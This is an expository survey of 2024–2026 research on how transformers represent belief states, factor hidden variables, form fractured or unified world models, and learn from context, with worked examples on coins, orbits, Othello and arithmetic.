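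The most convincing test used processes in which the corrections alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that one head would not be enough. A network with one head formed an incomplete pattern and predicted worse. A network with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

This gives a mechanism as well as a pattern, but for a very simple case. In Mess3, an earlier token's influence depends almost entirely on its distance, whereas in ordinary text it also depends on what the token is and what surrounds it. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP's contribution less completely, and they do not explain why gradient descent arrives at this solution.

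### Beliefs about several things at once

A text usually depends on many things at once, such as its language, its topic and who is speaking. Representing a belief about every combination of these would take an enormous number of dimensions.

Take five factors with three hidden states each. Together they have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. A joint belief gives each combination a probability, and since these add up to one, the last follows from the others. That leaves 242 free numbers. A separate belief about one factor has three probabilities that add up to one, so it has two free numbers, and five separate beliefs have only 10. In general, for factors with d₁, d₂, … states, the two counts are

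joint: (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1
factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …

| Three-state factors | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion | 40 |

Separate beliefs are enough if the factors are independent given the text so far. Suppose a speaker is a doctor with probability 0.7 and is indoors with probability 0.6. If these are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the correct value for each combination, such as 0.42 for a doctor indoors. But suppose the speaker is either a doctor indoors or a patient outdoors, with equal probability. Each separate belief is then 0.5, and multiplying them gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25. Two of those combinations are impossible, but the separate beliefs can't rule them out because they don't record the connection between job and place.

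This scheme can work even when the factors affect one another, as long as the observer can update its belief about each factor separately once it has seen the token. If the beliefs start out independent, they then stay independent.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which scheme transformers learn. They ran five processes in parallel: three versions of Mess3 and two others whose hidden state also needs three numbers before normalisation. At each step, every process produced a hidden sub-token. Three processes had three possible sub-tokens and two had four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. They gave each combination an arbitrary number and trained transformers on these numbers alone, so nothing in a token showed that it combined five sub-tokens.

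The transformers learned to represent the parts separately. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. This number dropped below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions for the same 95%. The main networks were too small for that, with only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 dimensions, which had enough room, gave similar results.

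To check whether the factors had separate subspaces, the researchers varied one factor at a time while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, while all of the activations together occupied 12. These numbers would have been equal if the subspaces were perpendicular, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. Even the token embeddings, before any layer had run, had about 12 important dimensions. Separate codes for the sub-tokens would need 12 dimensions, with two for each set of three sub-tokens and three for each set of four.

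Superposition would work badly here because all five factors are present at every token, so overlapping subspaces would constantly interfere. Overlap is useful within a single factor's subspace, however, because contexts that lead to similar beliefs get similar vectors.

The way a transformer produces probabilities may partly explain this result. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of five separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The output layer can compute this sum directly from five separate subspaces. A shortage of space doesn't explain the result, because these networks had spare dimensions, and neither does an explicit penalty on large weights, because the researchers used no weight decay.

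### Factoring when it costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues then replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one, so that separate beliefs about each factor were no longer adequate. The factors become linked because the observer can't tell which tokens are random. For example, a token that looks very unlikely for one factor is more likely to be noise, so the observer should also trust it less as evidence about the other four.

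At every noise level Shai and colleagues tried, the networks first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near that number with a little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into extra dimensions and recovered some of the missing accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are inherently biased toward factored representations, even when these don't give the best predictions.

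The order of events is clear, but the networks might pass through a factored stage only because gradient descent often learns the largest improvements first. Beliefs about the separate factors probably provide most of the possible reduction in loss, and the links between factors only a smaller correction. This explanation doesn't require any stronger bias toward the factored form, and at high noise the networks did eventually leave it.

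The preference also seems weaker in other kinds of network. In recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, the variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. But in wider recurrent networks, the variance spread over more dimensions and matched the factored prediction less closely.

The experiment also can't show that the networks keep information about the distant future in factored form, because in these processes the belief about each factor corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next sub-token. It can still distinguish separate from joint representations.

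### From synthetic processes to language models

Shai and colleagues think it plausible that large language models also factor their representations. They expect the pressure to do so to be extreme, because a joint belief about everything in a text could never fit in the residual stream. This is a good reason to expect some form of compression, but it does not show that models use perpendicular subspaces. A model could also merge rare combinations, ignore weak connections or keep joint beliefs about only a few closely related things. Researchers also have no list of the hidden states behind natural text to check a model's representations against.

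One way around this is to hide a known variable in ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated 400,000 short documents with the language model Gemma-2-2B, pushing its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on the text and looked inside it for estimates of which direction was active.

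| Reader of the text | Correct direction identified | R² with the ideal belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, which knows the whole process | 76.2% | 1 |
| Model trained on the ring text | 57.7% | 0.49 |
| Model trained on text with jumps to any direction | 52% | 0.41 |

Guessing would identify the direction 12.5% of the time, so the model trained on the ring text did track the hidden variable, though only roughly. But the model that had never seen the ring did almost as well on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight styles of text, not from knowing how they follow one another.

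The ring showed more clearly in the arrangement of the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a false ring. He then compared all 2,520 possible orders around a circle. The true order fitted best of all the orders in the model trained on the ring text, but its fit was unremarkable in the other models. But the circle accounted for only 38% of the variance among the averages, and Jerpelea did no causal tests.

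Searching an existing model for beliefs is harder. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for them in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, with only a few active at once. Levinson grouped related features and found 13 groups whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs over three or four states would.

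Such a shape could arise by accident if each feature covered its own region. If the position inside the triangle represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two text samples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

The causal results were much less clear. Levinson pushed the activations towards different corners and checked whether the model's text changed to match, but random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones. The highest-scoring group, which also passed the prediction test, seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But its advantage held only near the corners, where one state dominates, and disappeared in the interior, where a belief should be most useful. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

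Two other studies suggest that pretrained models do not separate information into perpendicular subspaces as cleanly as the small transformers do. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent the mean and spread of a series of numbers in the prompt. These estimates lie on a curved surface that is not simply the sum of a curve for the mean and a curve for the spread. This is consistent with the theory, because how much a number should change the estimate of the mean depends on the spread. But it shows that models need not represent two natural quantities separately.

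*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) provides a closer test, because its variables change independently as the text goes on. The representations of the variables add together, as in a factored representation, but some of their subspaces are not perpendicular and carry overlapping information. Changing one variable in such a model could also disturb what the model represents about another.

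## Whether good prediction requires one coherent model of the world

Developers pretrain a foundation model once and then adapt it to many tasks. According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the central presumption behind these models is that a model that predicts well must have found the compact rule behind its data. The paper compares going from prediction to the rule with the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Newton found the laws of force and motion that explain the ellipses and much else. If the presumption is sound, a low loss is evidence for premise 3; otherwise, researchers have to look for structured representations separately.

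### Equal outputs from different internals

Suppose a network has to add a 20% sales tax to the price of any of 100 products. One network multiplies every price by a single shared weight of 1.2. Another has a separate weight for each product, all equal to 1.2. A third uses two shared weights, a = 1.2 and b = 0, and multiplies the price of pencils by a + b and the price of chickens by a − 2b. All three give the right answer for every price of these two products, so they have the same loss on them.

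Now suppose the tax rises to 25%, and each network trains on new examples about pencils only. These are the answers for a price of $10:

| Network | Pencils before | Chickens before | Pencils after | Chickens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared weight | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| Separate weights | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.50 | 12.00 |
| Mixed weights | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.50 | 11.75 |

In the mixed network, gradient descent raises a and b by equal amounts, to 1.225 and 0.025, so the multiplier for chickens falls to 1.175. No one could have predicted this from the original loss. Sharing isn't always better, though. If the tax had risen only for pencils, only the network with separate weights would have gotten both products right.

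### Fractured entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, like the separate tax weights. They call it entangled if functions that should be independent affect one another, as in the mixed network. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with one function for each capability and no interference between them. ("Factored" has a looser meaning here than in the work on belief states, where it means perpendicular subspaces.) They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, even when the outputs are perfect.

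Their main evidence is the pair of networks that draw the same skull. The skull is nearly symmetric, and in the evolved network this symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network trained by gradient descent has the same architecture, but the symmetry doesn't appear until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or close an eye while leaving a recognisable skull. In the other network, such changes only distort the picture.

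The second network still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined other directions in the activations and changed many weights at once. They ran these checks because orderly features could be spread across many units, and inspecting one unit at a time would miss them.

They suspect that the order of learning matters. Picbreeder's users had no target and simply kept the images they found interesting, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face. When earlier researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce specific Picbreeder images, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. So the problem may come more from having a fixed target than from gradient descent.

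The skull example is weak evidence about language models. Each network learned only one picture, and its training data included every point in it, so a general notion of symmetry couldn't help with other pictures. A language model's training text uses arithmetic in many contexts, so a reusable procedure would be much more useful. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fracture occurs anyway, partly because a language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop separate shortcuts for each, but they haven't shown this. The small transformers that learned factored belief states were also trained by gradient descent, so ordinary training doesn't always lead to fracture.

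Some large models have behaved inconsistently on similar tasks. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. These are small samples from old models, and the inconsistency may have causes other than the lack of one coherent model of the world. For example, replacing a word in a sentence can make the next word ungrammatical, which isn't a problem with numbers.

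GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it might have acquired a unified procedure or become accurate while remaining fractured, so correct answers can't refute their hypothesis. A better test is how a model adapts to something new, since the three tax networks differed in how they adapted.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others when the data leave several possibilities open. Vafa and colleagues measure it with what they call an inductive bias probe:

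1. Choose a candidate model of the world, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

If the pretrained model extrapolates from the states, each copy should make the same prediction for two inputs with the same state, and should often make different predictions for inputs with different states.

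For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. One hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. But it did badly on the probe, whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

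They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the transformer's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was

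F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't involve distance at all. When a simple comparison model received the true state directly, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

Vafa and colleagues probably read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. One fine-tuned model made all five sets of predictions, so the search may just have found no short formula that fitted its errors. The results for the comparison model show that the search works, but the transformer's task was harder because it had to infer masses and distances from a series of positions.

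A planet's orbit around a much heavier star also reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires. The researchers partly addressed this objection with controls. They supplied two true force values from each test orbit, which should be enough to determine constants such as mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about those masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

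In a smaller test, the researchers gave three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces, so the models had to infer that too. Newer models may well do better.

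### Testing the representation or the fine-tuning

The probe tests a pretrained model and a fine-tuning procedure together, so a good representation could score badly if fine-tuning on 100 examples fails to use it. Vafa and colleagues' results for Othello partly support this objection. The table compares a transformer pretrained on Othello games with one that started from random weights. The first two rows are probe scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

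| Measure | Not pretrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different predictions for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy on which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy on which colour has more edge pieces | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining left the transformer's probe scores unchanged or made them worse. But it made the transformer much better at learning to answer actual questions about the board, so it must have produced something useful that the probe didn't detect. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning, so the probe doesn't measure a fixed property of the representation. When the researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for telling different boards apart rose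 from 0.36 to 0.85.

Vafa and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they set out to study how a model learns rather than what someone can read from its activations. Several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and a standard probe can't show which of them the model uses. Across the kinds of network they tested, scores on the inductive bias probe correlated with performance on the questions about the board, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97.

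They also found a likely reason for the low Othello scores. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The training objective most directly rewards getting the legal moves right. A transformer can also attend to all earlier moves again at the next step, so its representation at any one step doesn't need to contain the whole board. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows more generally that two models can match on a task and still differ in which irrelevant information they discard.

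### A compact rule other than Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to the way positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of any other two, so the model has to learn which bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and in its embeddings the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. With embeddings this imprecise, a model can't measure distances accurately, so it can't compute a force that depends on them.

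Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that the models learned to cope with small errors. They varied how many past positions a model could use, and then fitted linear probes to its activations to look for two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
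| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws can predict the next position from only the last two if the time steps are short. With more positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. In this experiment, the models with long contexts seem to have learned to do this. Their representations were less Newtonian than those of the models with short contexts, but their predictions were more accurate because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

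The setup is simpler than Vafa and colleagues' because every star has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. A linear probe also doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. But the result weakens the claim that a transformer without Newton's law has only a patchwork of heuristics, since it may have a compact rule that nobody tested for.

It also suggests that a learner with limited resources can be right to prefer a less fundamental rule. If the only task is to continue undisturbed orbits, the ellipse is the better tool. The catalogue of objects in the Game of Life is a similar case. But such a rule can fail when conditions change. If another star passed close to a planet, the planet would leave its ellipse, but Newton's laws would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to predict cases far outside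 its training data.

### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Language models also seem to do some arithmetic with partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models solved basic problems by combining many heuristics, such as rules that apply only when a number or the result falls in a certain range. Kumar and colleagues cite a later study in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the sum was around 92.

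Rules like these can combine to give exact answers. If one rule puts a sum between 88 and 97 and another gives its last digit as 5, the sum must be 95. A set of rules that covers every case this way is a good algorithm, even if it is unfamiliar. The case for fracture depends on rules that cover only some inputs or give conflicting answers.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. Two simpler cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, conflict in this example. The models were accurate when the two quantities were very different, but much less so when they were close.

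The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer to the other. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each set of information explained. "Close" means the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other.

| Information used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two lengths | 69% | 2% |
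| Each length on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

In close comparisons, the model's preferences were strongly related to the two cues and almost unrelated to the actual lengths. Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the models' activations with activations from other questions. This changed the answers as predicted more often when the replaced parts tracked the differences in number and unit than when they tracked the lengths themselves. Replacing the parts that tracked the lengths still worked better than chance, so the models represent the converted quantities to some extent.

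All these tests required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons before answering can write out the conversion. The models tested are also much weaker than the best ones available in 2026. The study shows that heuristics persist in models trained on a lot of text about measurement, but it does not show that stronger models still depend on them.

### Whether more data would help

Kumar and colleagues think more data is probably the best hope for repairing fractured representations. A network that had to draw trillions of different skulls might do best to learn once that skulls are symmetric. They expect fracture to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are scarce. They also suggest that grokking could be part of the repair, because a network may discard memorised answers after forming a general procedure. But grokking depends on settings such as weight decay and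 dataset size, and nobody knows how often anything like it happens in a large model.

The orbit experiments suggest that the form of the data can matter more than the amount. Vafa and colleagues' transformer did not learn an accurate map of space from twenty billion tokens. In a simpler version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that more data improved the map, but reducing the number of position tokens helped most. Another option is to change the training objective, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a loss, based on an autoencoder, that is meant to produce unified factored representations.

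Better compression might not be enough on its own to produce a coherent model. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of one picture of a skull doesn't need a separate control for opening the mouth, because the mouth never moves. The evolved network has such a control anyway. Compression favours a separate control only if the data include mouths in different positions.

### What low loss determines

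Simple algebra shows why outputs can't settle how a network represents things. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one matrix and then by another, so its output is W₂W₁x and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix G,

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The network on the left has a different hidden representation, GW₁x, but the same output for every possible input, so the two networks would score the same on any test set.

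Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks of this kind and found that a network can have low error on new data, or be robust to noisy inputs, without its representation being tied to the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does tie the representation to the task, because it leaves the network much less freedom in how it represents its inputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the separation between outputs and representations to nonlinear networks. So if language models have orderly representations, accurate outputs alone can't explain them, and something else must contribute, such as the network's design or the path training takes.

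*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes the stronger claim that minimising prediction error systematically produces fractured representations. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. The freedom to choose G shows that a model can have low loss and disorganised representations, but it doesn't show that training favours them.

Low loss constrains what information a model has. A perfect predictor must distinguish any two contexts that imply different probabilities for what comes next, but a very good one can ignore a distinction that rarely matters. If ignoring a distinction adds 10 bits of loss on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per token. The model could still fail completely on an evaluation that tests that distinction.

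Success at many different tasks is stronger evidence of a coherent world model than a low average loss is. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden or random, and to less general agents. The theorems apply to agents that pursue goals, so they don't cover a model known only to have a low loss on text. They also don't show how an agent stores the information that can be recovered from its behaviour. For example, anyone could recover the 20% tax rule from the answers of the network with 100 separate weights.

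## Why next-token prediction produces learning from context

Premise 4 is that compact, structured representations let a model adapt quickly from a prompt. Two more direct arguments for adaptation start from the training loss. If they hold, a network with a low enough loss must learn from its context, however it represents what it knows.

Both arguments involve two learners. The training algorithm changes the weights as it works through the whole corpus, and the trained network changes its predictions as it reads a prompt with its weights fixed. Given the prompt "maison: house, chien: dog, pain:", the network already has the French and English vocabulary from training, and it infers from the two complete pairs that the text is a list of translations. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both kinds of learning in code length. It defines the value of a context as the code length it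 saves, and it treats the learning curves of a model that reads the context and of a model fine-tuned on it as two prequential codes for the same text.

### The loss at each position

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that learning from context is a mathematical consequence of predicting the next token well:

1. The expected loss on a sequence of L tokens is a sum, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L. Each c_ℓ is the expected loss on the token at position ℓ, given the ℓ − 1 tokens before it.
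2. Each term has its own floor, h_ℓ, which is the average uncertainty about that token for a reader who knows the true distribution. A network reaches the lowest possible total only by reaching the floor at every position.
3. Suppose the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever a reader starts. Then h_{ℓ+1} ≤ h_ℓ. A predictor at position 10 could ignore the first token, which would leave it with the same problem as at position 9, so the extra token can't make its best average loss worse.
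4. The loss of a fully trained network therefore stays level or falls as the context grows.

Riechers and colleagues call this fall "in-context learning". This broad use of the term covers both noticing that a text is in French and working out a new task from examples. The result holds on average, so a surprising word can still leave a reader less sure of what comes next.

The argument does not refer to how the network represents its context. If the argument is right, low loss would still imply some adaptation even if premise 3 were false.

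How far the loss falls depends on the source. With repeated tosses of a single biased coin, it doesn't fall at all, because earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. With a source that never emits two 1s in a row but is otherwise random, only the previous token helps predict the next one. Neither source can produce the long, gradual improvement that language models show.

### Two coins, and many

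The gradual improvement comes from training on a mixture of sources, because the context helps the model identify which source the current text came from. Such a mixture is non-ergodic, meaning that a single sequence from it, however long, does not represent the whole. In a library, for example, you can't learn the statistics of cookbooks by reading more of one novel.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. An observer knows this but doesn't know which coin is in use.

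Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the toss costs 1 bit. If it lands heads, the observer gives the first coin a probability of 0.9, and the probability of heads on the second toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The case of tails is the mirror image. The expected code length of the second toss is therefore

−0.82 log2 0.82 − 0.18 log2 0.18 = 0.68 bits.

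By the eleventh toss, the observer's average loss is 0.470 bits, almost as low as the 0.469 bits for someone who knows which coin it is. Each coin's tosses are independent, so the whole reduction comes from identifying the coin. Over a long sequence, the observer's extra loss relative to that person adds up to 1 bit, the information needed to identify one of two equally likely coins.

More coins take longer to tell apart. The last column below is for a very large number of coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1.

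| Toss | Two coins, bits | Very many coins, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.846 |
| 11 | 0.470 | 0.777 |
| 101 | 0.469 | 0.728 |
| Limit | 0.469 | 0.721 |

With two coins, the remaining excess shrinks exponentially. With very many, it shrinks more slowly, because there is always a finer distinction left to make between coins with similar biases. Riechers and colleagues show that after ℓ tosses the excess is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, or 0.72/ℓ bits, so doubling the context only halves it.

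Riechers and colleagues expect ordinary text to combine fast and slow versions of this. A reader can identify the language of a text almost at once, the genre a little later, and the author's attitude perhaps only after several pages. A single word can identify some sources, while others differ only in how often the same words appear.

### How well networks follow the theory

Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from coin flips and other simple sources, and compared the loss at each position with the lowest achievable loss, which they calculated. The models' loss approached this minimum as training went on. Without a special token at the start of each sequence, the networks trained on coin flips did not reach the minimum at the first few positions.

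In another experiment, half the sequences mentioned "Mr. Wonka" and half "Mr. Dursley", with the names scattered among filler words. A trained transformer was uncertain at the first name in a sequence and very confident at later ones. Recurrent networks ended up with almost the same loss as the transformer at every position. They did this without induction heads, the attention heads that transformers can use to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and which recurrent networks can't form. This supports the claim that the adaptation comes from the data and the objective, and that the architecture affects only how a network carries it out.

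*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports an even closer match. On sequences of up to 20 tokens from processes with hidden states, the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.68 million weights differed from the exact answer by less than 0.0001 bits on average. On sequences of 50 tokens, longer than any it was trained on, the difference was still only about 0.03 bits.

The theory also implies that performance on one task depends on all the tasks in training. For texts from source c, the best-trained network's loss at a given position is the average of

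−log2 [ Σ qᵢPᵢ(context and next token) / Σ qᵢPᵢ(context) ],

where qᵢ is the share of training sequences that came from source i, and Pᵢ is the probability that source i gives to the text. Every source in the training data appears in both sums.

When the coin is fair, context makes a network's predictions worse before it makes them better. For a network trained on very many coins, the loss on the first toss is 1 bit, the minimum. The average loss on the second toss rises to about 1.085 bits, because either result on the first toss makes a biased coin seem more likely. The loss then returns towards 1 bit, exponentially fast if the network was trained on only three coins and much more slowly if it was trained on many.

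Real text behaves broadly as the theory suggests. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the code length per character in four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For web text, it was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, but for poetry it seemed to level off. In the model they trained themselves, predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving much during training, while those from long contexts kept improving.

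Mixtures may not explain all of this. Scheibner and colleagues consider whether every text has a fixed hidden character that a reader identifies more and more precisely. For this to be the full explanation, the words would have to be extremely predictable once the reader knew that character, at less than half a bit per letter. They favour an explanation based on direct dependencies between distant parts of a text. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, instead attributes the slow fall to uncertainty about the effective grammar behind a text. Riechers and colleagues accept that nested grammatical structure can produce a similar curve without any mixture, so the curve's shape alone can't show whether a mixture is responsible.

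### Training as a search for a learner

A well-trained network's predictions improve with context. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that the predictor it forms from that context tends to be simple.

They treat the trained network as a learning algorithm, T. Given the examples so far, T produces a temporary predictor, which exists only in the network's activations. The loss over a prompt containing examples d₁, d₂, …, d_n is

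Σ −log2 p_{T(d₁…d_{t−1})}(d_t).

This is a prequential code length in which reading one more example takes the place of retraining.

Suppose the examples are noisy points on a straight line. After four points, a learner could fit a curve that passes through all of them, but the curve would probably miss the fifth point badly, lengthening the code. A learner that always predicted the same value would also do badly. A learner that finds the line early produces the shortest total code. Pretraining lowers this total length over a huge number of sequences, so it selects weights that make the network good at fitting predictors to a few examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same idea to call a model simple if a learner needs few samples to acquire it.

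Two steps in this argument need support. The first is from a short code to a simple predictor, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They study the quantity that Finzi and colleagues used to estimate description length, which is the prequential code length minus the data's code length under the final model. If the final model fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected value of this quantity is an upper bound on the model's description length. The bound assumes a code tailored to the training algorithm, so the model's description could still be long in an ordinary programming language. Their experiments used normally trained image classifiers, not predictors formed from a prompt.

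The second limitation is that a full prequential code has to include the training program, which the loss does not count. That program is short when it is ordinary gradient descent, but here it is T, a trained transformer that may have billions of weights. A network that had stored one dataset outright would encode that dataset in almost no bits without having learned how to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues rule this out by averaging over many different tasks, since storing the answers to one does not help with the others. The loss still does not penalize a complex T, so the argument gives a reason to expect simple temporary predictors, but it relies on limited capacity or the biases of training to keep the learner itself simple.

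### Comparisons with other learners

To test the idea, Elmoznino and colleagues compared a standard network with a control that differed only in its training objective. Both networks read a set of examples and then answered a query. The standard network's query was always a new example, while the control's was one it had just read, so training rewarded the control only for fitting the examples it had. Both had to compress the examples into a short vector before answering, which prevented the control from simply looking up the answer.

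The researchers used three families of tasks: fitting noisy linear functions, fitting sums of three sine waves, and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In Mastermind, the network receives guesses at a hidden eight-digit code, each with a score for how many digits are right, and has to predict the score for a new guess. They trained each network on 10,000 tasks from one family and tested it on 100 new tasks from the same family.

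With few examples, the standard network made better predictions on all three families, and its advantage was larger on the harder ones. With many examples, the two performed equally well, as the theory predicts, because more data makes overfitting less likely. When the researchers had the networks output the coefficients of a polynomial, the control used high powers to fit the noise in 15 data points, while the standard network produced curves close to the true ones.

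The second comparison was with a small network trained from scratch by gradient descent on each set of examples. The in-context learner again did better with little data, even when the researchers added weight decay or early stopping to gradient descent. This comparison is less informative than the first because the in-context learner had already seen thousands of tasks from the same family. Some of its advantage must come from what it had learned about such tasks, rather than from a preference for simplicity.

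With more data, gradient descent caught up with the in-context learner on two families and overtook it on Mastermind. The in-context learner underfit on Mastermind, meaning its predictor was too simple for the amount of data. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest two reasons. The in-context learner gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, while gradient descent can run as long as needed. The in-context learner must also fit its predictor in the activations, whose number grows in proportion to the network's width, while gradient descent stores its predictor in the weights, whose number grows with the square of the width.

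An objective that rewards fast learning doesn't guarantee that a particular network can learn fast, because architecture also matters. Among the designs tested, only a transformer without the short summary vector did well on Mastermind, but two designs without attention outperformed it on sequences from hidden Markov models.

### Simple compared with what

The standard network could have favored straight lines because they are simple or because it had trained on them. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities using Markov chains. In an order-1 chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and in an order-3 chain, on the three before it. Every order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so an order-3 model can fit data from either kind.

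A transformer trained on a mixture of both kinds used the simpler statistics when its prompt came from an order-1 chain. The ideal Bayesian predictor does the same. For V possible symbols, it charges an order-s account of a T-token prompt a penalty of roughly

(V^s (V − 1) / 2) log2 T bits.

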